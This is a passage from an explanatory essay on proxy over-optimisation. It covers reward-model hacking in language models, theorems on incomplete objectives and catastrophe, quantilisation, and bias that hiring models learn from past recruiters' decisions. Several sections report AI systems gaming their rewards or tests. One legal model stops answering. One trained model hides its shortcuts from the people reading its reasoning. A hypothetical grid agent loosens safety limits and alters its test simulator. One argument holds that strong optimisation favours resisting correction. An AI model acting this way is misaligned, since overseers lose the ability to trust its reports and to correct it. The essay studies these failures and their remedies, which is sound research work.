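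The formula is less helpful for choosing a budget. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pC), but nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. Even with p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the upper limit levels off at a K of about 12.6, while the method that comes close to it stops improving at about 6.3. For best-of-n, these values correspond to roughly 800,000 and 1,500 answers per prompt. The formula also describes a plateau rather than a decline, because the proxy in the proof makes the best possible use of the data. A real reward model can be confidently wrong about answers unlike those it has seen, and then optimising past the plateau does harm.

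The experiment used best-of-n and also approximated the result of reinforcement learning by reweighting ready-made answers. It did not use human choices or train a language model against the proxies. The lesson still applies beyond language models. An employer who builds a model from 50 employees and uses it to pick the top few of 2,400 applicants is probably relying on finer distinctions than the data can support.

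### A legal model that stopped giving answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. They wrote the reward by hand instead of learning it from choices. It counted citations, legal jargon and words, and correctness did not affect it. The prompt asked the model to end each reply with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

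During training, the average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of replies with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

The true reward stayed nearly flat even though the model got much worse. This reward is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, 50% of replies were right and 40% were wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, about 7% were right and 4% were wrong, for an average of about 0.03. A model that guesses and a model that rarely answers get nearly the same true reward, so anyone monitoring the reward should also count missing answers.

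Part of the cause was a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) on each reply. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed, so replies grew until they were cut off before the final line, where the answer belonged. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell how much of the collapse came from this cut-off and how much from a learned tendency not to answer. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before, but that is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, it was right in one case out of five.

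Accuracy did not improve early in this experiment. On the smaller test set, it fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so staying close to the original model did not prevent the drop. The experiment used one model, one training run and an unusually bad reward, so it provides little evidence about how often this happens with better rewards.

Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect when replies looked more like legal writing than their content warranted, but it also failed because it depended almost entirely on length. Training pushed the score close to its maximum for nearly every reply, whether right or wrong. A check on a proxy needs to use information the proxy does not already reward.

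### Training that hid shortcuts

Penalties are also proxies. If developers penalise signs of shortcuts in the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), used one training run to estimate how training affects written reasoning. Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

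In a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when a monitor misses some violations, training can favour the ones it misses. Developers who read a model's reasoning to find shortcuts can therefore lose some of their evidence if training also puts pressure on that reasoning.

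### Stopping early

The most direct remedy is to stop optimising before the true score falls. The illustrative best-of-n curve is nearly flat around its peak, so the stopping point does not have to be exact. But somebody has to measure the true score, or at least something closer to it than the proxy, because the proxy score keeps rising even after the true score starts to fall.

In the legal experiment, checking a few dozen answers after 45 steps would have revealed the problem. A limit on KL divergence would have done so only if it had been set extremely low. An equivalent check in hiring is Gui and colleagues' audit of the top-scoring band, which takes months because the people hired have to do the work first.

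### Penalising distance

Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, so that training maximises

average M − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is to allow large changes in behaviour only if they bring a large gain in the proxy.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping, making training settle at a smaller distance from the starting model. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score, so the gap between them widened. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Sahoo and Shenk used a weak KL penalty, and accuracy still collapsed.

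Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward has heavy-tailed errors. A model can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, yet give answers that are no better on average than the original's.

For example, suppose that an answer from the original model scores above t with probability 1/t³, so a score above one million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A new model gives its usual answers 99.9% of the time and one of these million-point answers the other 0.1%. Its average score rises by about 1,000. Its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹⁸) − 0.001 ≈ 0.034. Even with λ = 1,000, the penalty would be about 34 points, far less than the gain of 1,000. If the extreme scores are due to error, the rare answers are no better than ordinary ones, and the new model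 does no better on the true goal.

With a normal distribution, the same KL divergence could raise the average score by at most 0.26 standard deviations. Probability falls so fast as scores become more extreme that making extreme scores more common requires a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also proved that, when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true goal, relaxing the penalty can raise the true goal's value without limit.

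The failure proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Best-of-n would need around 10¹⁸ tries to find one of the million-point answers in the example. Most of Kwa and colleagues' tests suggested that reward models have light tails. In that case, the more immediate danger is probably the one in the legal experiment, where the proxy overrates answers that are already easy to reach.

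### Combining reward models and scoring cautiously

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust an answer less when their scores for it differ. Suppose three models score one answer 6, 6 and 6, and another 10, 9 and 2. The second answer has the higher average, but a pessimistic rule that ranks answers by their lowest score puts the first ahead. A milder rule subtracts from the average an amount that grows with the spread of the scores.

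Pessimism helps most where there is little data. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showing that a model trained on pessimistic reward estimates can succeed where one trained on ordinary estimates fails. The result holds only if the comparisons cover the relevant kinds of answer well enough. However, a pessimistic rule also rejects some good but unusual answers.

Aouad and colleagues cite work that found a benefit from using ensembles, or groups of reward models. This work includes a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles have the same limitation as groups of similar evaluators in hiring, whose members share biases. If every reward model learned from the same choices that longer answers are better, all of them will overrate a long, empty answer, and their agreement will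 make the score look reliable.

Developers can correct a shared error of this kind by asking people to compare the answers that the model gives after some optimisation, then training a new reward model on those comparisons. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance into k such rounds would add β × d × log k to the true score under reinforcement learning. They assumed, but did not test, that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The method also depends on people judging the new answers, including those that the current reward model scores badly, so it is harder to use where people do not see low-scoring cases.

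## When an over-optimised objective leads to catastrophe

Over-optimisation can do much more damage when a system acts on the world to raise its score, because the system can use up things that people value but the score leaves out. By comparison, a language model that stops answering legal questions is useless but does little damage. Most of the mathematical results on selection also describe a mild failure, in which the top scorers are no better than a random draw from the pool.

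### Goods that the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of attributes that people care about. People want more of each attribute, but they all depend on the same limited resources, so past some point one can increase only if another decreases. The designer's objective includes only some of these attributes, and a machine keeps changing the world to increase that objective.

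Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example with two goods, x and y, whose true value is x + y. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, which makes each extra unit of a good cost twice as much as the last, and neither good can fall below zero. The best affordable combination is about 3.32 of each, with a true value of 6.64. Suppose a system starts with 3 of each and maximises x because nobody can measure y. This is one path it could take:

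| Stage | x (measured) | y (unmeasured) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| y cut to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| y cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| y cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Spending the spare budget on x helps. Once that budget is gone, the system can raise x only by taking resources from y. Each unit taken from y adds less to x than the one before, and the last adds only 0.08 units. Anyone who valued y would refuse that trade, but the objective does not include y, so the system accepts the trade for any gain in x.

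Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an optimisation process converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute the objective includes.

The harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. If y could drop to −10 in the example, x would still rise only to 4.32, and the true value would fall to about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete objective can push true value below any level, whichever attributes it omits, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough and one other condition holds. The condition is that, for any chosen level of value, going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or below that level in value. Diminishing returns, with some technical assumptions, guarantee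 this condition.

A system that recommends online content illustrates the result. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective counts only the first two. True value rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective counts.

Neth objects that the condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, even though a proxy can still do harm under such a measure. The condition also doesn't guarantee harm when the omitted goods cannot fall far. If the same system starts with 2 of each good, it ends with a true value of 4.25, up from 4.

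Neth proposes a different condition: the world starts with more than the minimum of some good the proxy omits, and every feasible world with the minimum of that good would be worse than the starting one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off. Starting with 3 of each good meets this condition, but starting with 2 of each does not. The result covers only where the process ends, not how soon the decline begins.

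### An agent that knows its environment

Omitting goods is only one way an objective can be wrong. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's wishes any objective would need to contain before a very capable agent could safely maximise it.

A consequentialist objective scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. A designer can use one to reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The alternative is to score actions directly, for example by training a system to imitate people, but then there is much less hope that the system will do things people cannot.

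In the model, an outcome is the whole course of later events, and a policy is a complete rule for how the agent acts. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The true goal G gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies the proxy M without knowing what the agent will later discover about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest average M.

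For example, an electricity company might use an agent to maintain the software that runs its grid. M counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, so there are fewer shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. M improves while the risk of a disastrous blackout grows. A designer who noticed this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

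The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy uses no information about the environment or about G. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average G that an uninformed policy can achieve. It represents how things stand before anyone deploys the agent.

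An uninformed objective also contains no information about G, but the agent maximising it knows its environment perfectly. A superintelligent robot maximising the score that a random network gives to its camera images would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, whatever that did to people. The clumsy robot is safer because it cannot achieve anything. The best average G from an uninformed objective is the primordial value, which Marklund and colleagues expect to be near zero and far below V₀.

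A catastrophe then means that the average G is below some threshold T. T can be as high as V₀ or as low as half a standard deviation above the primordial value. If T equals V₀, even a slight deterioration counts as a catastrophe, so the term has its everyday meaning only when T is well below V₀.

### How much information a safe objective needs

The main theorem sets a minimum for the number of bits of information about G that M must contain if the average G is to reach T:

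bits ≥ D / p

D = T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))

B is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of G under the best uninformed objective. D is a KL divergence that grows as B shrinks, and B is smaller when an agent is less likely to reach a good outcome by accident. A capable agent aiming for a particular outcome has some probability of being able to bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest such probability for any outcome.

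With T = 0.5 and B = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, M must contain at least 2.3 billion bits about G. A person's choice between two answers gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion choices, compared with the 100,000 labelled pairs in Gao and colleagues' experiment. If p is one in a thousand, the minimum is only about 2,300 bits.

The division by p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. In a simplified version of the proof, each outcome is randomly given one of 1/p labels, and the agent can reach only the outcomes with one particular label. It picks whichever of these has the highest M. For this choice to be acceptable often enough, M must tend to rank acceptable outcomes highest within each label. Information about outcomes with one label does not help to rank those with another, so the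 designer has to supply about D bits for each of the 1/p labels.

An order to do nothing would be short and fairly safe, but it scores actions, so the theorem does not cover it.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent, though as illustrations rather than measurements. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes to allow for everything the agent could encounter. The formula gives such large numbers only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare, and nobody knows how rare they are.

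The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, and that an outcome's value is unrelated to how attainable it is. Neither assumption holds in ordinary life. Someone who learns that people dislike one blackout can infer a lot about how they would view others, and small changes to the present are easy to make and mostly tolerable.

Marklund and colleagues address part of this in another theorem, which groups outcomes into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same value, and the values of different clusters are unrelated. The same formula holds, except that p is now the average chance of reaching the most attainable cluster. They argue that p could still be tiny, assuming that when one outcome in a cluster is out of reach, the others are too.

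This looks like the weakest step in the argument. A cluster such as "the grid keeps running safely" contains a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. Then p is close to 1, and the minimum falls to D, which is only a few bits in the example. Acceptable clusters might be much narrower, since a grid can run safely while disaster happens elsewhere, but the theorem takes the clusters as given and does not show how wide they are.

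### Why limited capability can help

Marklund and colleagues call their companion result Goldilocks' law. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, and then maximises

λ × average M − KL

Here KL is the distance from that starting point, as in the penalty for language models, but a larger λ means more optimisation pressure.

The theorem applies when the number of policies and outcomes is finite and some of the starting policies may turn out better than others. Then, however few bits about G the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give an average G above V₀.

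The proxy in the proof is a faint copy of G plus random noise. A small λ makes policies with a higher M slightly more likely. The noise favours good and bad policies equally, while the copy of G favours good ones, so the average G rises at first. As λ grows, the agent concentrates on the few policies with the highest M, and large errors have more effect on which policies it chooses.

This guarantees that a useful setting exists, but not that a designer can find it or that the gain is large. The proof also relies on a conveniently chosen proxy. An objective with systematic mistakes could do harm from the start. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent's capability also limits its benefits.

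### Harmful objectives that pass a test

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine researchers who release an agent after guaranteeing that its objective agrees with human values in almost every state of the world. The agent's power to optimise then grows without limit. The paper defines an objective as catastrophic if this process always drives human value to its lowest possible level, a stricter definition than Marklund and colleagues' threshold.

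In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which it can set in four combinations. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. An objective could value the other three correctly but give the crash a 1, and an agent maximising it would always cause the crash.

Cross and colleagues prove that this problem remains however accurate the objective is, if the world can vary continuously and people's values change smoothly from state to state. For any tolerance and any permitted rate of disagreement above zero, some catastrophic objective passes the test. They construct one by adding a very thin spike to the true value function at the worst possible state. If the spike covers one state in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random states would miss it about 90% of the time.

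In a finite world, an objective sometimes has to be wrong about more states to be catastrophic. Suppose that people consider 200 of 1,000 states perfect, with a value of 1, and give the others various lower values. No objective can score a state above 1, so a catastrophic objective must underrate all 200 perfect states and overrate the worst one, which makes it wrong about at least 201 states.

Including every good in the objective does not solve the problem either, because the weights can still be wrong. With Neth's budget, maximising 19x + y drives y to zero, just as maximising x alone does. But maximising 2x + y gives a true value of 6.47, only slightly below the best possible 6.64. A harmful set of weights always exists, but in this example the harm depends heavily on how wrong the weights are.

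Cross and colleagues do not estimate how often training produces catastrophic objectives. They call the spike unnatural and expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Some evidence suggests that training favours simple functions, which could make an isolated spike unlikely, but any estimate of its probability would depend on how one measures simplicity.

### Objections and replies

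Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking have done little harm. Their theory predicts this for agents with limited abilities, but the record would look the same if reward hacking always stayed harmless, so it is not evidence for or against the theory.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only objectives fixed in advance, but designers can also change an objective when something goes wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how revision could work. In the budget example, once x is 4 and y is 2, spending a little more of the budget on y adds four times as much as spending it on x, so an overseer should make y the objective for a while. Repeated revisions like this keep improving the outcome if the system changes the world slowly enough for the overseer to react, and if it sacrifices omitted goods only to free resources for counted ones. A wasteful system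 could destroy a lot of y for a trivial gain in x before anyone reacted, and the only sure protection against that would be to switch it off immediately.

Another remedy is to forbid changes to anything the objective omits. If y must stay at 3, x stops at 3.58 and the true value is 6.58, close to the maximum. But the system then has to avoid changing many things that nobody has listed.

Neth replies that choosing the right revisions requires measuring every good and how much each one matters, and designers who could do this would hardly need a proxy. A more modest policy is to stop whenever things get worse, but somebody must still notice the effects, which may be delayed or have other causes. Wang and colleagues report that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but by less each time. People must also be able to correct the system, yet Maier and colleagues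 argue that strong optimisation favours systems that resist correction, because restrictions rule out some of the highest-scoring actions.

A further objection is that real agents do not know their environments perfectly or find the best possible policy. Developers often stop training early and deploy a model whose parameters no longer change. Such a model is not explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when it would be safe. Maier and colleagues argue that imperfect training makes matters worse, because it adds new discrepancies to those already in the objective. But incomplete optimisation also puts less pressure on the proxy, which can help, as Goldilocks' law shows. A theorem about perfect maximisers therefore gives little reason to expect a catastrophe from imperfect agents, although they are not necessarily safe.

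### Quantilisation

Designers can limit optimisation without making an agent less knowledgeable. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one way to do this, called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for it with a system that tries to make money on the stock market without considering whether it causes a crash.

The method starts from a base distribution, a set of possible actions with probabilities that people trust, such as the trades human traders would make. The system ranks the actions by M and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

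With q = 0.01, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as before, so the expected cost cannot rise more than 100-fold. In general,

expected cost ≤ base cost / q

Suppose that one trade in 1,000 causes a crash with a cost of 1, so a trade picked at random has an expected cost of 0.001. In the worst case, all the harmful trades rank in the top 1% and make up a tenth of that group, so a trade picked at random from it has an expected cost of 0.1. A maximiser would be certain to cause a crash if the highest-scoring trade were harmful.

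Random choice also helps in the earlier example of job candidates with inflated scores. A lottery among the top 10% would on average pick a much better candidate than the top scorer.

The bound assumes that the base distribution is safe. A 100-fold increase in risk may be acceptable if the original risk is tiny, but not if it is moderate. The base distribution also has to stay the same. If applicants know that an employer draws at random from everyone above a certain score, more of them may game the test, which would raise the base cost.

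The essay *When to use quantilization* explains that quantilisation gives the best possible guarantee when an action's hidden effects can only be harmful. If they can also be beneficial, large gains from some actions may hide large losses from others in the base distribution's average, and the system might select only the harmful actions. When gains and losses can both be unlimited, only simply imitating the base distribution keeps a guarantee. According to the essay, this is the more realistic assumption for a fully autonomous agent with a general task.

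The simple bound also covers only a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of 0.01. The whole sequence has a base probability of 10⁻²⁰, but a system that quantilises each step separately with q = 0.01 could take all ten actions with certainty. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it relies on the assumption that costs are independent.

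A quantiliser never takes an action that has zero probability in the base distribution. If that distribution contains only what human researchers would try, the system cannot find a cancer treatment that none of them would have considered.

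## What a hiring model learns from past decisions

Quantilisation is only as safe as the human behaviour it starts from. A hiring model trained on past decisions relies on that behaviour even more, because training treats those decisions as the right answers. If recruiters favoured one group, a model that fits their decisions very well can favour the same group. The bias can enter through the label the model learns to predict and through the features it uses.

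### Whose judgement a label records

An employer's records usually offer several possible labels, which depend on different people's decisions.

| Label | Whose decision it records | What can affect it besides ability |
|---|---|---|
| Was interviewed | The recruiter who read the CV | Assumptions about a name, college or career gap |
| Was hired | The interviewers and the hiring manager | Rapport at interview, and whether the applicant accepted |
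| Was rated highly | A supervisor | Who got the good assignments, and whom the supervisor likes |
| Stayed for a year | The employee, or the employer who dismissed them | Pay, commuting, caring duties, treatment by colleagues |

The last two labels are closer to the true goal because they describe what happened at work. But employers have them for fewer people, since they can't rate the work of applicants they rejected.

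Even with good records, someone has to decide what counts as success. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists sales, cultural fit and retention as possible criteria and calls the choice a biased process. Cultural fit is the most subjective of these, and it can just mean similarity to the people already there. Hilligoss writes in *What's the Deal with Algorithmic Discrimination* that CV-screening models often learn from employees' CVs paired with measures such as sales or rate of promotion. Promotions are also managers' judgements, and sales depend partly on which customers managers assign to each employee.

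How long someone stays in a job can be a troublesome label, even though it is a fact rather than an opinion and many employers want low turnover. Xiao (2025), in *Secondary Bounded Rationality*, points out that selecting on predicted tenure may disadvantage women if they leave sooner on average, and argues that unbiased data alone cannot correct this. Even with accurate records, if women left because managers kept passing them over for promotion, the model would in effect penalise later female applicants for the firm's treatment of women.

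*Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*, an article in a Colorado law review, describes a tool that predicts attendance from how often people have missed work for health reasons. An employer who rejects people on that basis could break American laws that protect disabled and pregnant workers, even though the tool makes no explicit reference to either group.

### Why a more accurate model can be less fair

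Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B applied to a firm. In each group, 500 were qualified, and all the qualified applicants would have done the job equally well. Recruiters hired only qualified applicants, but they hired 40% of those in group A (200 people) and 20% of those in group B (100 people).

Three models learn to predict "was hired" from these records, and each recommends 300 people from a new pool just like the old one. The first model's only input is whether an applicant is qualified. It gives every qualified person a 30% chance of being hired, so the employer chooses among them at random and gets about 150 people from each group. The second model is also given something that reveals the applicant's group. It correctly gives qualified people in group A a 40% chance and those in group B a 20% chance, so its top 300 all come from group A. The third is given everything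 that influenced the recruiters and predicts each of their decisions perfectly.

| What the model uses | Recommended from A | Recommended from B | Number the recruiters would also have hired | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification only | 150 | 150 | 90 | 1.0 |
| Qualification and group | 300 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Everything that influenced the recruiters | 200 | 100 | 300 | 0.5 |

Of the three models, the least accurate is the fairest, and the perfectly accurate one reproduces the recruiters' bias exactly. The second model is more biased than the recruiters, because selecting only the highest-scoring candidates turns a moderate difference in probability into total exclusion. All three models recommend only qualified candidates, so the employer does not get better candidates by using a more accurate model.

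As with any poor proxy, neither held-back records nor a larger sample would reveal the problem, because the same recruiters made all those decisions.

### Features that stand in for sex, race or age

Deleting the applicant's group from the file is a remedy only if nothing else in the file reveals the group. In the example, the deletion would then turn the second model into the first.

Real files usually contain other clues. Yang (2020), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, gave the House of Representatives several examples in *Ensuring a Future That Advances Equity in Algorithmic Employment Decisions*. Leaves of absence tend to count against women with caring duties and people with disabilities, and a graduation year reveals age. Postcodes can indicate race because many American neighbourhoods remain segregated. Hobbies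 are also clues. In an example from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), captaining a college softball team suggests that an applicant is a woman.

Some of these features also help predict something the employer legitimately cares about. People who live close to work tend to stay longer, as Yang notes, so a developer who deletes the postcode loses some information about retention along with the information about race.

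CV features that are each weakly correlated with sex can predict it much better together. Suppose that equal numbers of women and men apply, and that each of five independent features appears in 60% of women's CVs and 40% of men's. Each feature alone has a correlation of only 0.2 with sex, but if a CV contains all five, the probability that a woman wrote it is 88%. A simple count of the five features has a correlation of 0.42 with sex, and a count of 20 such features has a correlation of 0.67. A developer who checked the features one at a time might reasonably approve them all.

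### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known example comes from Amazon. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on interviews with five people familiar with the project, describes programs that Amazon started building in 2014 to review CVs and give candidates one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models used about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs and were trained on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

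By 2015, the company had realised that the system was not treating men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. The system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as coding in particular languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

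A mostly male pool of applicants does not by itself explain the penalty. If 900 men and 100 women apply and a firm hires 10% of each, the word "women's" does not help predict who got a job. It does help if recruiters hired women at a lower rate than men, or if the training compares the firm's past hires, 90% of whom are men, with people in general. Dastin does not specify which label Amazon used. In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman (2018) favours something like the second explanation, arguing that a tool that looks for CVs resembling those in its training data is almost bound to reproduce the existing workforce.

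Amazon's engineers edited the programs to be neutral towards the terms they had found, but Dastin's sources said the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort people. That seems right, since the models had tens of thousands of terms to use, and the preference for certain verbs would have been much harder to spot than a penalty on "women's".

Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Goodman attributes this to discrimination, but Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, that its results were close to random, and that executives lost hope in it. The case is good evidence that a model can learn a preference for men from old CVs, but weaker evidence that bias alone will make a company abandon a tool.

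The report also does not give the size of the penalties or the number of women they affected. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations. Dastin's sources said that recruiters never relied on the recommendations alone.

### Jared and high-school lacrosse

Another popular story has much less evidence to support it. In Yang's version, a CV-screening company found that its model's two strongest indicators of success were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Hilligoss treats the story as established and concludes that the model was selecting affluent white men because past employees had fit that description.

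Mark Girouard, an American employment lawyer, told the story to the news site Quartz in 2018. One of his clients was considering the tool, and the finding came from the vendor's own audit. Neither the client nor the vendor is named, and outsiders cannot examine the audit. The story is an anecdote, with no details about how large the training sample was or what "success" meant.

Without those details, the finding could have been a coincidence. Girouard had warned of this a year earlier in *Big Data in Hiring* (2017), a page from his law firm, Nilan Johnson Lewis: "With enough data points, you can always find statistical correlations." Suppose a vendor compares 50 good employees with 50 poor ones on 1,000 irrelevant traits, each found in five of the 100 people. By chance alone, about 28 of these traits would occur only among the good employees.

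More data would have removed the link between high ratings and being named Jared or playing lacrosse if it was a coincidence, and confirmed it if managers really tended to rate well-off white men highly. The anecdote fits both explanations, so it is a poor example of bias learned from past decisions, although people often use it as one.

### An experiment with simulated bias

Researchers can rarely test how much bias a commercial model has learned, because vendors keep their models private and nobody knows who the best applicants were. *Study of the influence of a biased database on the prediction* (Wang, Saillet and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using invented applicants.

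Five candidates competed for each simulated job. Each had five measures of ability, and the candidate with the highest average counted as the best. Each also had five attributes that a recruiter might discriminate on, and five other features that correlated with those attributes at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The researchers describe a correlation of 0.2 as common in organisational psychology and 0.8 as very rare.

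The simulation then introduced two kinds of bias. Under discrimination, the recruiter ranked candidates whose attributes fell below a threshold behind everyone else, regardless of ability. Depending on the threshold, this affected between 3% and 97% of candidates. Under what the paper calls self-censorship, candidates from stereotyped groups did worse on the tests themselves, as people sometimes do when a test reminds them of a stereotype. The simulation lowered these candidates' ability measures by amounts ranging from mild to severe.

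The researchers trained five standard algorithms on data from 5,000 simulated jobs, showing which candidates had succeeded. The algorithms were two versions of logistic regression (which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability), a nearest-neighbour method (which compares each candidate with similar past ones), a small neural network and a support vector machine. The researchers then checked how often each algorithm picked the truly best candidate for 500 new jobs, and repeated the exercise with 100 datasets for each setting.

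When trained on unbiased records, the algorithms picked the best candidate up to about 97% of the time. With biased records, this fell to about 55% in the worst cases. Random picks would be right 20% of the time, so the algorithms were still learning something about ability. The support vector machine did no better than plain logistic regression, although the researchers had not fully tuned the more complex methods. The nearest-neighbour method sometimes did slightly better with mildly biased records, but was the weakest method when the records were unbiased.

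Wang and colleagues also trained the algorithms on anonymised files, which left out the five attributes but kept the features that correlated with them. Anonymising improved predictions by about 25% on average when the bias was strongest and the correlation was 0.2, but made almost no difference when the correlation was 0.8.

The weights in the logistic regression show why. When the files were complete, the algorithm used the attributes themselves and mostly ignored the features correlated with them. Once the researchers removed the attributes, it gave weight to the correlated features instead. Even when both the bias and the correlation were weak, each correlated feature still had a statistically significant effect in just over half of the simulations.

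Some of the settings are extreme. If the threshold excludes 97% of candidates, all five candidates in a competition fall below it about 86% of the time, and the recruiter then chooses entirely on the attributes. The researchers also measured how often the algorithms missed the best candidate, which is a loss to the employer, rather than how selection rates differed between groups.

The result for weak correlations may also be too encouraging. In the simulation, each correlated feature is linked to a different attribute. On a real CV, many features can be linked to the same attribute, and 20 features that each have a correlation of 0.2 with it can together reveal a lot about it. Wang and colleagues ask how to anonymise a CV so that correlations with the sensitive attributes stay below 0.2. A useful limit would have to apply to all the remaining features together rather than to each one separately.

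Anonymising candidates' files also does not correct scores that are already too low. If a stereotype makes some candidates do worse on a test, their lower scores remain when the file no longer shows their group. An employer who knew the size of the effect could correct for it, but only by knowing who belonged to the group.

### Compared with human screeners

Defenders of hiring models can reply that the biased labels came from people, and that the alternative to a model is usually more decisions by those same people. Dan Jurafsky, a computer scientist quoted by Stanford University (2026), says that many earlier studies showed racial bias in human hiring decisions. Xiao, a critic of hiring algorithms, accepts that human evaluators often process information unsystematically and that standard procedures can reduce errors.

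Ten recruiters might each have their own whims, such as a dislike of long CVs or a soft spot for rowers. A model trained on all their decisions averages out many of these whims, so it may judge applicants better than a typical recruiter among them. But averaging does not remove a preference that all ten share.

Developers of hiring models can also measure something other than similarity to past hires. Yang mentions Catalyte, a company that uses online assessments to find people who could become good software developers. Its recruits have included truck drivers and fast-food workers, whom a search for CVs like those of existing software developers would probably have missed. Yang gives no figures on how well these recruits did compared with others, so the example shows only that such a design is possible.

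Whether a model improves on the recruiters therefore depends on its label and features. In the two-group example, the recruiters hired 100 people from group B. The model that used only qualifications would recommend 150, and the model that could also detect the applicant's group would recommend none.

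## How missing outcomes narrow the pool of candidates

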